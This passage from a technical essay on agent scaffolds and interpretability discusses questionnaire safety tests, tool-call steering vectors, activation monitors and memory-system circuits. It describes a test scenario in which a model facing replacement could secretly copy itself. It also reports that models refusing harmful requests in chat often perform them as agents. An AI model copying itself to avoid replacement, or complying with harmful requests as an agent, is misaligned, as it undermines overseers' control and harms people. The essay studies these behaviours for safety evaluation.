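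Counting the model as a component doesn't help much. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks, and solves none if either the model or the scaffold is missing. The formula gives each 30 points. If we include the power supply, all three get 20, although the power supply is only a background condition. The formula uses only final scores, so it can't distinguish a working part from anything else the agent needs. To do that, a researcher has to follow what happens between input and output, as Xu and colleagues began to do when they counted malformed commands.

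### Predicting the agent from the model's answers

Many safety tests question a bare model and treat its answers as evidence about the agents developers will build with it. This relies on the assumption that a model's responses to described situations generalize to its behaviour in real situations when it has a scaffold. Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Edward James Young call this assumption "scaffold-generalization" in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*.

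They illustrate their doubts with two inputs. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that it works at an AI company, that a safer version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself. It then has to say whether it would. In the agent version, the news of the replacement is in one cheerful email among lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy. Nobody mentions copying or asks a question. The agent would have to notice the email, work out what it means for itself and plan the steps on its own. A model's "no" to the question could therefore be sincere and still be weak evidence of what the agent would do.

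The evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect is of uneven value. One scaffold raised success on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that a scaffold can greatly increase what a model is able to do, but not that it makes the model more inclined to do harm. Studies of refusal are more relevant. Models that usually refuse harmful requests in a chat often carry out the same requests as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another study, standard safety training of a misaligned model improved its behaviour in chat but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and the question open.

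They also argue that nobody would bother to develop scaffolds if the bare model's responses already revealed their effects. This isn't convincing. If a scaffold added 34 points to every model's score, developers would still want it, and anyone could predict the agent's score from the model's. Even when an agent behaves differently from the bare model, its score is predictable as long as the difference is about the same for every model, meaning that model and scaffold hardly interact.

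The best reply to their paper is therefore that agents do behave differently, but the difference does not vary much between models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) offers some support for this. It analysed 60,112 safety outcomes and found that the scaffold's average effect explained a small share of the variance and its interaction with the model a negligible share.

Lewontin's objection applies here too, because a factor can have a large effect and still explain only a small share of the variance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents behave safely 95% of the time in one scaffold and 85% in another. Unsafe behaviour is three times as common in the second, but if both scaffolds have the same number of outcomes, the choice of scaffold explains under 3% of the variance, because most of the variation is between outcomes within each scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* also found that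 the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was 3.2 times as large as the scaffold's average effect, and it warns policymakers that the averages can be uninformative. So the reply makes it reasonable to hope that questionnaires can rank models roughly by safety, but using one to estimate how often a particular agent will do harm would require checking the answers against that agent's behaviour.

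### Moving a function out of the weights and back

Developers can also change which part of the system does a job. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have moved capabilities from the weights to the prompt and then to the surrounding code. Memory stores hold facts the model would otherwise have to recall, skill files hold procedures it would otherwise improvise, and protocols fix the format of exchanges with tools and other agents.

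Zhou and colleagues borrow the cognitive scientist Donald Norman's idea that a shopping list replaces the task of recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognising items on a page, without enlarging anyone's memory. If this is right, "moving a function into the scaffold" is a loose description, because the model ends up with a different task. With BashOnly, Qwen had to compose a command to edit a file. With Atomic, it named the file, the old text and the new text, and ordinary code made the replacement. Its malformed commands almost disappeared, but it pointed tools at wrong targets more often (0.97 times per trajectory, up from 0.52). Xu and colleagues think the stricter tools may simply have exposed mistakes that went undetected with the command line.

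A function doesn't necessarily move into the scaffold when the scaffold provides a place for it. When Xu and colleagues gave models a scratchpad, the models often wrote the same reasoning in it that they produced without one.

Sometimes the model itself moves a function into code. In another ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra could run its own code, and for a maze game it wrote a navigation program and later added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. Such programs can do the search that the network would otherwise have to do by generating text. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. His rule keeps people from moving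 the skill under test into the scaffold.

Training can move a function from the scaffold into the model. In context distillation, developers train a model to respond without a certain prompt as it did with that prompt. Deliberative alignment, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young discuss, trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers, so the rules no longer have to be in the context.

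To check whether training has moved an instruction from the prompt into the weights, an experimenter can delete or rewrite the instruction in the prompt. The behaviour should persist if the instruction is now in the weights, but disappear or change with the text if it still depends on the prompt. The agent may act identically before and after the move, but an interpretability researcher would have to look for different mechanisms. Before the move, she can patch activations between two prompts with different instructions to find where the network reads them. Afterwards, the context contains no instruction to vary, so she has to find out how the network retrieves it from the weights, perhaps by comparing the new weights with the old.

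## How a model decides to call a tool

The note-taking agent can save a locker code only if the model responds to the user's message by calling `save_note` instead of writing an ordinary reply. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this decision by patching activations between prompts with different instructions. They also removed parts of the prompt scaffold and measured how often the model still called a tool, so their results cover both the network and the text it reads.

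### Prompts that differ in one verb

Most of the analysis uses Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. Gong and colleagues turned off its written reasoning so that the first token it generates is either a special marker that opens a tool call or the start of a direct answer in ordinary text. They could then determine the model's decision with a single forward pass by checking whether the marker was the most likely first token.

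Agent prompts run to hundreds of tokens, so it is hard to know which part to vary. In coding tasks, changing one verb is often enough to change whether the model calls a tool. With a file-writing tool available, "Save the function body in solve.py" leads to a tool call, while "Explore the function body in solve.py" leads to text, even though the rest of the prompt is identical. Gong and colleagues built 500 such pairs from five action verbs (add, build, complete, save, write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review, study). They used 300 pairs for the analysis and held back 200 for testing. They kept only pairs in which the verb changed the decision, so the results apply to prompts where wording is decisive, which may be a small share of what users write.

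### The tool-call vector

For each test pair, they copied the residual stream at one layer and one position from the run on the action prompt into the run on the analysis prompt, then checked whether the model opened a tool call. Patching worked best at the verb in early layers and at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first output token, in later layers. At that last position in layer 24, the patch produced a call on every test prompt.

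The tool-call vector is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt at this point. If $h(x)$ is the residual stream there, then

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left[h(x_i^{\text{action}}) - h(x_i^{\text{analysis}})\right]$$

On the test pairs, the marker's average logit was 32.28 after action verbs and 25.11 after analysis verbs, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector to the analysis prompts raised their logit to 32.50, and subtracting it from the action prompts lowered theirs to 24.80. Dividing each change by the gap gives the two scores:

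$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{32.50 - 25.11}{7.17} = 1.03 \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{32.28 - 24.80}{7.17} = 1.04$$

A score of 1 means the vector changes the logit as much as the verb does, so the vector has a slightly larger effect than the verb in both directions. It also changed the decision on every test prompt.

In the second test, subtracting the vector moves an action prompt to roughly where analysis prompts usually are, and calls stop there. "Necessity" is a strong word for this result because the test doesn't rule out other ways the network could produce a call.

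Layer 24 is also somewhat easy to disturb. In a separate check, adding a random vector of the same length there produced calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts, compared with at most 0.3% at the neighbouring layers. The tool-call vector produced calls on 100%, so its direction matters, but a minority of those calls might have occurred with any vector of that length.

### Removing parts of the prompt

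Gong and colleagues then divided the prompt scaffold into role instructions, a tool schema that describes the tool and its arguments, and a format template that shows how to write a call. They measured the marker's average probability on the 200 test tasks, with either analysis verbs or neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process".

| Prompt scaffold | Neutral request | Analysis request | Effect of wording |
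|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.8486 | 0.0038 | 0.845 |
| No tool schema | 0.9521 | 0.4108 | 0.541 |
| Schema replaced by neutral text of equal length | 0.7311 | 0.1553 | 0.576 |
| Format template only | 1.0000 | 0.9952 | 0.005 |
| No format template | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The effect of wording is 0.845 with the schema and 0.541 without it. The formula used above for models and scaffolds gives an interaction of 0.304 between wording and schema, so a little over a third of the 0.845 effect depends on the schema.

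Removing the schema also shortens the prompt, which could affect the result. The replacement text controls for this. With it, the effect of wording is 0.576, so length would explain about 0.035 of the interaction and the schema's content the other 0.269. However, the replacement text itself cut the probability of a call after an analysis request from 0.41 to 0.16, even though it didn't describe any tool.

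These figures depend on the scale, as the HAL scores did. Probabilities can't fall below zero, so wording seems to have no effect once the template is gone, but the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have no lower limit. Approximated from the average probabilities, the effect of wording on the log-odds is about 7.3 with the full scaffold, 3.4 without the schema and 2.7 with the replacement text. On this scale the schema more than doubles the effect of wording, and prompt length explains none of the increase.

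On the log-odds scale, the effect of wording is 6.6 without the template, close to the 7.3 in the full scaffold. Adding the template raises the log-odds by about 16 for neutral requests and 15 for analysis requests. The effects of template and wording are therefore almost additive, and wording only seems to need the template because a call is so unlikely without it.

With the format template alone, the model opens a call nearly every time, even though the prompt describes no tools. This is possibly because the template's instructions include the marker that opens a call, and attention heads can copy tokens from earlier in the context. Removing the template would then remove the text to copy. The measure also counts only this marker, so it would miss a call written in another format.

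Whether the model called a tool depended on both the scaffold and the user's message. With the full scaffold, greetings and unrelated questions never led to a call. On a separate set of 300 tasks, the call rate was 32.3% when the task had no verb, 86.7% with a neutral verb and 100% with an action verb. Without the scaffold, an action verb produced no calls.

Whether a verb counts as an action verb depends on the available tool. When the tool wrote files, "Write" led to a call in 100% of requests and "Review" in 4%. When the tool submitted reviews, "Review" led to a call in 100% and "Write" in 34%. Switching from the file-writing tool to the review tool therefore lowered the call rate for "Write" by 66 points and raised it for "Review" by 96, an interaction of 162 points. "Review" had suppressed calls in the coding prompts only because the file-writing tool couldn't carry out a review.

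### A default and its suppression

Gong and colleagues conclude that the scaffold creates a tendency to call a tool whenever the prompt contains a task. Analysis verbs suppress this tendency, while action verbs mostly do not. On this account, the tool-call vector is largely the reverse of a suppression signal.

The vector forms late in the network. At the last prompt position, the two kinds of prompt hardly differ along its direction in the first fifteen layers, and the difference grows sharply in layers 20 to 23. MLPs write 77.7% of the difference in those four layers, and attention heads write the rest. To see what the MLPs contribute, Gong and colleagues used transcoders to split their outputs into features, and gave each feature $f$ the score

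$$\kappa_f = (\bar a_f^{\text{action}} - \bar a_f^{\text{analysis}})\,\langle w_f, \hat\mu_\Delta\rangle$$

The first factor is how much more active the feature is on action prompts than on analysis prompts. The second is how far its output $w_f$ points along the tool-call vector. A feature can therefore widen the gap either by promoting calls on action prompts or by suppressing them on analysis prompts.

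Features more active on analysis prompts contribute about twice as much in total as features more active on action prompts, and the imbalance is greatest in layer 23. One layer-23 feature is most active on prompts containing "discuss" and "explore", and its output points towards tokens such as "nowhere", "none" and "nothing".

Switching off the five features with the largest suppressive scores raised the tool-call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%, with no change to the prompts. Switching off five random suppressing features from the same layers gave a rate of 2.5%. This is good evidence that the chosen features suppress tool calls, but they are only part of the explanation. Removing them closed 8.8% of the gap along the vector, and about three quarters of the prompts still got a text answer.

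In another experiment, they swapped all the MLP outputs in layers 20 to 23 between the two prompts of a pair. This moved each prompt about three quarters of the way along the vector towards its partner. Analysis prompts then led to calls 95% of the time, but action prompts still did 93% of the time. The threshold for calling therefore seems to lie near the analysis end of the vector, which is what we would expect if the model calls by default and only a large shift towards analysis prevents it.

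What counts as the default depends on the baseline, though. Compared with neutral verbs, which led to calls 86.7% of the time, action verbs add little and analysis verbs remove almost all calls. Compared with tasks without a verb, which led to calls 32.3% of the time, action verbs add 68 points and analysis verbs remove only 32. Neutral verbs such as "handle" and "process" arguably imply action themselves. The experiments with features show that suppression happens, but how much of the difference between action and analysis verbs it explains depends on the baseline.

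### The model's part and the text's part

The tendency to call a tool depends on both the template and the network. Removing the template while leaving the weights unchanged almost eliminates the tool-call marker. But the template works only because the network responds to it, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 to write its calls in this format. The tendency therefore can't be divided into one share from the template and another from the network.

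In the experiments, the template shows how to open a call and makes one likely. The schema describes an available action, and the network compares the user's verb with it. The result appears in the activations at layer 24 but not in the text itself.

Like the notes file, the template is outside the mechanism if the phenomenon is the marker's probability in a fixed context, but it can be part of the mechanism if the phenomenon is how a user's request leads to a tool call. The template stays the same whatever the user asks, but the network uses it differently depending on the request. Gong and colleagues found three attention heads, one in layer 29 and two in layer 33, that attend more to the template after an action verb. On analysis prompts, adding the tool-call vector at layer 24 raised the layer-29 head's direct contribution to the marker's logit from 1.43 to 6.91, close to the 6.99 it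 contributes on action prompts. So the verb affects the output partly by changing how these heads use text that the scaffold supplies.

Gong and colleagues found a similar vector in all seven models they tested, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families. Sufficiency ranged from 0.81 to 1.03 and necessity from 0.61 to 1.04, and suppressing features outweighed promoting ones in every model. But they report the scaffold ablation only for Qwen3-8B, so the results don't show how strongly the other models' decisions depend on their templates.

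### The vector in longer conversations

The coding prompts are short and contain one request. Gong and colleagues also tested the vector on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, where the contexts had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, 16 to 43 tools and a history of earlier calls. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the calls that Qwen3-8B would otherwise have made, and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. A random vector of the same length stopped 1.5% of the calls and turned no text replies into calls.

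These effects are well short of the 100% on coding prompts. Adding the same vector raised the marker's logit by 7.39 on the coding prompts and by 19.42 in the conversations, while subtracting it lowered the logit by 7.48 and 5.55, respectively. Success rates also varied by model. In Qwen3-14B, subtraction stopped 97.0% of calls and addition produced calls in 73.0% of cases. In Qwen3.5-4B, the rates were 88.4% for subtraction and only 7.5% for addition.

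The vector did better on requests that imply a need for a tool without an instruction to use one, such as a question that begins "Is it true that". Subtracting the vector stopped 93.1% of the calls Qwen3-8B made on 160 such requests.

All these tests measure only the first token of the next reply. Gong and colleagues didn't evaluate whether an induced call names a suitable tool, has valid arguments or helps complete the task.

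### Choosing among tools

A model's decision to call a tool seems partly separate from its choice of which tool to call. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) found a direction for the first decision by taking the average activations for the questions most likely to trigger a call and subtracting the average for the least likely ones. Adding twice this difference raised Qwen3-4B's call rate from 0.07 to 0.82. The model still sent all its calls on factual questions to a search tool, 99% of its calls on arithmetic to a calculator, and 90% of its calls on string and date tasks to a Python tool.

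The extra calls produced by steering also raised accuracy on questions about obscure people and places from 0.29 to 0.56, with about 1.1 searches per question. But under very strong steering, some models began to generate malformed calls or the names of tools that didn't exist.

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed which tool a model chose by steering its activations. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt position over two or three example requests. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gives a direction from the first tool to the second. A list of 15 invented tools gives 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target. Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, adding the direction made the model name the target in 56% to 78% of pairs, compared with at most 1% without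 steering.

Many of the failures occurred because Wu and colleagues steered at the last layer and the last prompt position, which changes only the first generated token. Four of their tools have names beginning with "get", so changing the first token cannot switch a request from `get_weather` to `get_news`. That leaves 165 possible switches, and the models made 72% to 99% of them. Other failures suggest that the averages contain only coarse information. Steering never switched between `send_email` and `send_message`. On real APIs from the ToolBench collection, it usually reached the right subject area, such as finance, but reached the right tool in only 23% to 37% of pairs.

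Steering could work just by raising the score of the target tool's name, which would show little about how the model chooses. To check, Wu and colleagues built a second direction from the output weights for the tool names, which convert the final activations into logits. This direction switched at least as many calls as the original one at the last layer, but fewer in the middle layers of the three models they examined. They then removed the original direction's components along the output directions. At the best middle layers, 92% to 100% of its switches survived, while at the last layer at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched. So part of the choice already exists before the network turns it into a name.

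Wu and colleagues could also predict which tool a request needed by finding the closest average. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because a separate text-encoding model that saw only the request predicted the tool about as well. A network's activations reflect that a request is about the weather whether or not the network is preparing to call a weather tool.

### Monitoring the network before it acts

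A monitor can use a reliable correlation to flag likely wrong tool calls without identifying the mechanism behind them. Wu and colleagues found that wrong calls are more likely when a request is about equally close to two tools. They measured how well this signal predicts errors by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong call gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 across four models, but these estimates are rough because each model made only 13 to 61 errors.

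Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built a monitor that predicts before each step whether the agent needs a tool. They converted activations from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B into sparse autoencoder features and trained a probe on recorded agent trajectories. The probe was right on 75.3% of test steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes trained on the raw activations were more accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0%, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse features because a person investigating an alarm can see which features caused it.

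In a replay of 760 test episodes, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the monitor flagged about 75.5% of those failures. These warnings could be valuable before an expensive or irreversible action. But the GPT-OSS probe also wrongly predicted that a tool was needed in 225 of the 966 test steps (23%) that didn't need one, so an operator would have to deal with many false alarms.

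It is hard to tell what this monitor detects. Tatsat and Shater took their training labels from the next action recorded in the dataset, so the probe learned to predict what the task called for, not what the model was about to do. Its top features for GPT-OSS are described as "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language", among others, which seem to describe the conversation. Removing the ten highest-ranked features reversed the GPT-OSS probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases, but they were removed only from the monitor's input, not from the network itself. As Tatsat and Shater acknowledge, the result doesn't show that these features influence the model's own tool calls.

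A model's need for a tool and its decision to call one can also be mismatched inside the network. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, defined need separately for each model. A model needs a tool for a question if it gives at least one wrong answer in ten attempts without one. By this standard, the four models they tested made the wrong decision about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. The standard is strict, since a model that answers correctly nine times out of ten still counts as needing a tool.

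Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needs a tool and another to predict whether it calls one. Both probes often worked, but in the late layers at the last token, their directions were nearly at right angles. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that they need a tool but fail to act on it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) makes a similar claim, based on probes that predict need with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models.

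Both titles use the word "know" or "knowing", but the probes don't establish that a model knows when it needs a tool. A model is more likely to fail at multiplying long numbers than at adding short ones, so a probe could predict the need for a tool by detecting what kind of arithmetic the question contains. The network could represent the kind of arithmetic without representing anything about its own ability. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could compare questions of the same kind and length that the model gets right with ones it gets wrong.

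### What a direction leaves out

Gong and colleagues' probes could distinguish action prompts from analysis prompts at the last prompt position from layer 1 onwards, with an AUROC above 0.9. The tool-call vector takes shape about twenty layers later, which shows that finding a readable property in a layer can reveal little about where the decision happens.

Steering is stronger evidence because it changes what the model does, but a direction that steers successfully may not fully determine the decision. Chen and colleagues tested this by clamping, which sets every activation to the same position along their direction. If that position alone determined the decision, clamping it high should make the model call a tool whatever the question. In Gemma 4, the call rate rose from 0.01 at the lowest setting to 1.00 at the highest. In Qwen3-4B, it reached only 0.16, compared with 0.82 when they added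 the direction instead. Chen and colleagues suggest that the decision also depends on features of each question, which clamping partly removes.

Removing a direction can also mislead. When Chen and colleagues deleted their direction from the activations, Gemma's call rate rose from 0.37 to 0.90, even though the direction promotes calls. Deletion sets the activations' component along the direction to zero. That component averages well below zero in normal runs, so deleting it pushed the model towards calling. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, in five models, adding a direction suppressed tool calls and removing it raised them above their usual level. This fits the idea that the network normally holds calls back, but the increase could also depend partly on where zero lies relative to the component's normal average.

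A full mechanism would also include the components that produce the direction and use it. Gong and colleagues searched for a circuit with two automated methods. The first found 18 components in Qwen3-8B whose outputs, copied from the action run, restored the whole difference in score between the two prompts. But random sets of 18 components restored 97.7% of it, so the result is little evidence that those particular 18 are special. The second method ranked the connections between components and kept only the highest-ranked. The top 2,000 connections included all 18 components but restored none of the difference. Restoring 81% took 100,000 connections among 1,075 components. The tool-call vector therefore compactly describes a result that a large part of the network helps to compute.

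Gong and colleagues say they have not worked out how the network computes the vector from the scaffold and the request. The experiment with "Write" and "Review" shows that this computation has to relate the verb to the tool. But both prompts in each of their 500 pairs have the same tool, so patching between them can't show where the network uses the tool description. To find that out, a researcher could keep the verb "Review" in both prompts, give one the file-writing tool and the other the review tool, and patch between them.

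## Memory that persists across sessions

The note-taking agent's control code pastes the whole notes file into every session. This becomes impractical once a user has told an agent hundreds of things over several months. The agent then has to choose which facts to save, decide what to do when a new fact relates to an old one, and find the few facts relevant to the current question. Researchers call these operations writing, managing and reading. A mistake in any of them can go unnoticed, because the agent answers fluently whether or not it has the right facts.

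### The write, manage and read loop

Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, describe a memory system that works as follows:

1. A model call receives the two newest messages, a summary of the conversation and some earlier messages. It generates a list of facts worth keeping.
2. For each new fact, the control code searches the store and returns the ten most similar facts.
3. Another model call receives the new fact and those ten, and chooses an operation. ADD stores the new fact, UPDATE adds its information to an old one, DELETE removes a fact that the new one contradicts, and NOOP changes nothing.
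4. The control code carries out the operation.
5. When the user later asks a question, the code searches the store again and puts the most similar facts into the context. A final model call generates the answer.

The search relies on an embedding model, a separate network that turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. If $e_q$ is the vector for the query and $e_i$ the vector for a stored fact, the code ranks the facts by the cosine of the angle between the two:

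$$s_{q,i} = \frac{e_q \cdot e_i}{|e_q|\,|e_i|}$$

The language model takes no part in the search, so a researcher cannot learn from its activations why the search returned one fact and missed another.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) stores notes instead of single facts. Each note holds the original text, the time, and keywords, tags and a short description that the language model generates. When a new note arrives, the model also decides which older notes to link to it and whether to rewrite the keywords, tags and descriptions of its nearest neighbours.

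| Step | mem0 | A-MEM | Calls the language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Extracts facts as sentences | Generates keywords, tags and a description | Yes |
| Find related memories | Embedding search | Embedding search | No |
| Manage | Chooses ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP | Links notes and rewrites neighbours' descriptions | Yes |
| Change the store | Control code | Control code | No |
| Find memories for a question | Embedding search | Embedding search | No |
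| Answer the question | Uses the retrieved facts | Uses the retrieved notes | Yes |

Suppose a mem0 store contains a fact about a user's car, and she then mentions that she likes hiking. If the code always returns the nearest stored facts, however distant they are, it may return the fact about the car because the store contains little else. A small model that sees the two facts side by side may choose UPDATE, and the code then overwrites the fact about the car with the hiking preference. When she later asks about her car, the agent no longer has that fact in memory.

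The wrong choice came from a model call, and a better model would probably have chosen ADD. But the search returned an irrelevant fact as a candidate for updating, and the code overwrote that fact without keeping a copy. Developers can therefore prevent the damage without changing the network. For example, they could require a minimum similarity before the code treats two facts as related. The managing prompt in *Memory-R2* (2026) includes an instruction not to update or delete an entry merely because the search listed it as related. One variant of mem0 stores facts as a graph and marks outdated relations as invalid instead of removing them, which would at least make the mistake reversible.

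### Tracing the circuits behind each call

A 2026 circuit study examined what happens inside the network during the model calls in this loop. The researchers used Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and repeated part of the work on Gemma-3. They took their material from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about facts scattered through a user's earlier sessions with an assistant.

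Each of their prompts asks for a single operation and ends partway through the model's reply, so that the next token is the first one with any content. The managing prompt breaks off exactly where the name of the operation belongs. The writing prompt breaks off after the word "User", inside a call to a tool named `add_to_memory`, and the reading prompt breaks off where the answer begins. For each operation and model size, the researchers then did the following:

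1. They replaced the network's MLPs with transcoders and calculated how much each transcoder feature contributed to the predicted token.
2. They did this for 140 prompts and noted which features kept appearing among the most influential.
3. On 60 further prompts, they set the ten most recurrent features to zero and recorded the average change in the predicted token's probability, $\Delta p_{\text{circuit}}$.
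4. They repeated the test with random features from matching layers, which gave $\Delta p_{\text{random}}$.

The causal gap is the difference between these two changes. For managing at 0.6B, zeroing the chosen features lowered the probability by 0.209, while zeroing random ones raised it by 0.050:

$$\text{gap} = \Delta p_{\text{random}} - \Delta p_{\text{circuit}} = 0.050 - (-0.209) = 0.259$$

The study's text defines the gap as the difference between the absolute sizes of the two changes, which would make this one 0.159. The published figures for the larger models match the signed formula or are nearly the same under either definition.

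| Operation in mem0 | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.004 | 0.697 | 0.224 | 0.351 |
| Manage | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.172 | 0.048 |
| Read | 0.012 | 0.374 | 0.142 | 0.146 |

At 0.6B, only managing shows a clear effect, and the confidence intervals for writing and reading include zero. At 4B and above, all three operations show a clear effect. Gemma-3 gave the same order at 1B and 4B. The researchers conclude that small models can route memory decisions before they can reliably extract facts or base answers on them. They suggest that choosing among four words is easier to learn than producing an open-ended sentence. If so, using small models to manage memory is risky, because a well-formed UPDATE looks equally valid whether or not the model has handled the underlying facts correctly.

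This reading is plausible, but failing to detect a circuit doesn't show that the model has no mechanism. In the full mem0 pipeline, the 0.6B model captured 54.0% of the relevant facts and answered 34.0% of the questions correctly. The researchers also traced circuits only on prompts where the model had succeeded. Something in the network must have produced those successes, and their method could have missed it in two ways.

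One limitation is that transcoders replace only the MLPs, and the researchers held the attention patterns fixed during their interventions. Attention heads probably copy the locker code from the context, and such heads would not appear among the transcoder features even if they accounted for most of the behavior.

A mechanism can also be spread over so many features that zeroing ten of them makes little difference. The researchers explain the small managing gap at 14B this way, because they think the computation has become more redundant there. The same explanation might apply to the writing features at 0.6B, which are spread over ten layers and not concentrated in any of them.

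Managing and writing also aren't quite comparable operations. The predicted token determines the whole decision in managing, but in writing it is one word of a sentence, in a reply that has already committed the model to saving something. A-MEM has the model write a list of keywords instead of a sentence, and with A-MEM the researchers found a sizeable writing gap at 0.6B. They therefore claim only for mem0 that managing comes before writing. Whether a writing circuit is detectable at this size seems to depend on the output format the scaffold uses.

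*MemReader* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that equals or beats GPT-4o-mini at extracting memories, so a lack of parameters does not explain why small models extract facts badly. The model was trained specifically for this task by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a stronger model's outputs. The circuit study tested general-purpose models. It tested no Qwen model between 0.6B and 4B, so its writing circuit could first appear at any size in that range.

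### Does the base model supply the circuits?

Writing and reading memories use some of the same features near the end of the network, which the researchers call a hub. In the 8B model, the hub is around layer 34 of 36, and one of its features ranks near the top for both operations but not for managing memories in mem0. During reading, ablating the layer-34 hub lowered the predicted token's probability about 47 times as much as zeroing a random feature in the same layer. The hub is also in the last few layers of the 4B and 14B models.

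The researchers conclude that the hub is part of the base model and that memory frameworks only use it. In one sense this must be true, because neither framework changes the weights, so the base model could already compute anything the network computes under mem0. The more informative claim is that different frameworks lead the network to perform the same computation. To test this, the researchers repeated their analysis with A-MEM's prompts and counted how many of the top 30 features the two frameworks shared.

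| Operation | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Manage | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Read | 14 | 13 | 13 | 11 |

The transcoders for the 8B model contain nearly six million features, so two random sets of 30 would almost never share one, and the thirteen shared reading features can't be a coincidence. But they may not all concern memory, because the two reading prompts are almost the same. Both ask for a concise answer grounded in the provided memories and stop at the same point in the same reply format. The researchers wrote A-MEM's reading prompt themselves because its retrieval makes no model call that they could have studied.

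Another reason for caution is that the overlap in reading is highest at 0.6B, yet zeroing the reading features has no detectable effect at that size under either framework. In mem0, all the top reading features at 0.6B respond to formatting tokens. Some of the overlap at 8B could have the same source. A control prompt with the same ending but a task unrelated to memory would show how much.

For managing, the overlap is small at every model size and disappears at 14B. This is consistent with the claim that the base model supplies the computation, because the managing call does different tasks in the two frameworks. In mem0, it picks one word out of four. In A-MEM, it also rewrites descriptions, which requires extracting content, and at 8B the hub feature is the top-ranked feature for this call. "Managing" therefore refers to a step in the agent loop that can involve different computations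 in the network. The framework's prompt determines which of the computations available in the weights runs at each step.

To test directly what the hub does, the researchers also copied the activations of ten hub features from one reading prompt into an unrelated one. At 8B, this changed the most likely next token in 110 of 200 cases, compared with none when they copied control features from the same layers. The receiving prompt never produced the other prompt's answer. So these features strongly affect the answer but don't carry the remembered fact. The same procedure changed no predictions at 4B and 10 at 14B.

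The researchers think the hub controls how far the network relies on the memories it receives. They took 200 general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of France, and prepared versions in which the stored memory agreed with the well-known answer, contradicted it or was absent. If $z$ is the vector of hub activations, the memory-grounding direction is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{\text{support}} + z_{\text{conflict}}\right) - z_{\text{null}}$$

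They added $\beta d$ to the hub on the contradictory prompts and measured the change in the log-probability of the memory's answer minus that of the well-known one. At 14B, this worked both ways, changing the difference by −0.84 for $\beta = -2$ and +0.40 for $\beta = 2$. At 8B, subtracting $d$ lowered the difference by up to 0.85, but adding it never raised the difference by more than 0.13. At 4B, every addition or subtraction of $d$ lowered the difference, so $d$ behaves more like a general disturbance than a control at that size.

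They also claim that this direction is specific to memory. To show this, they presented the same facts either under a "MEMORY" heading or as ordinary context, and extracted a direction from each. At 8B, adding the memory direction to memory prompts changed the measure by −2.30, whereas adding the ordinary-context direction to ordinary prompts changed it by only 0.32. The negative sign is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where adding the memory direction at the same strength moved the 8B model slightly towards the memory's answer, by 0.10. Here it moved the model much further in the opposite direction, which the researchers treat as the expected result. Until someone explains the reversal, this experiment is weak evidence that the network handles text differently because it is labelled as memory.

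### Amplifying the circuits in a running pipeline

Most of these experiments measure a single token in a single call. In another, the researchers ran the full mem0 pipeline on all 500 questions while multiplying the writing and reading features by a constant. This test is more demanding because any effect on the writing call has to reach the answer through the stored text. The table gives the percentage of relevant facts captured.

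| Features multiplied by | 0.6B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.6 | 79.4 | 24.0 | 96.8 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 54.0 | 83.8 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| 2 | 53.2 | 83.8 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| 3 | 51.8 | 74.4 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| 5 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 93.2 | 79.4 |
| 10 | 54.6 | 86.6 | 91.8 | 96.4 |

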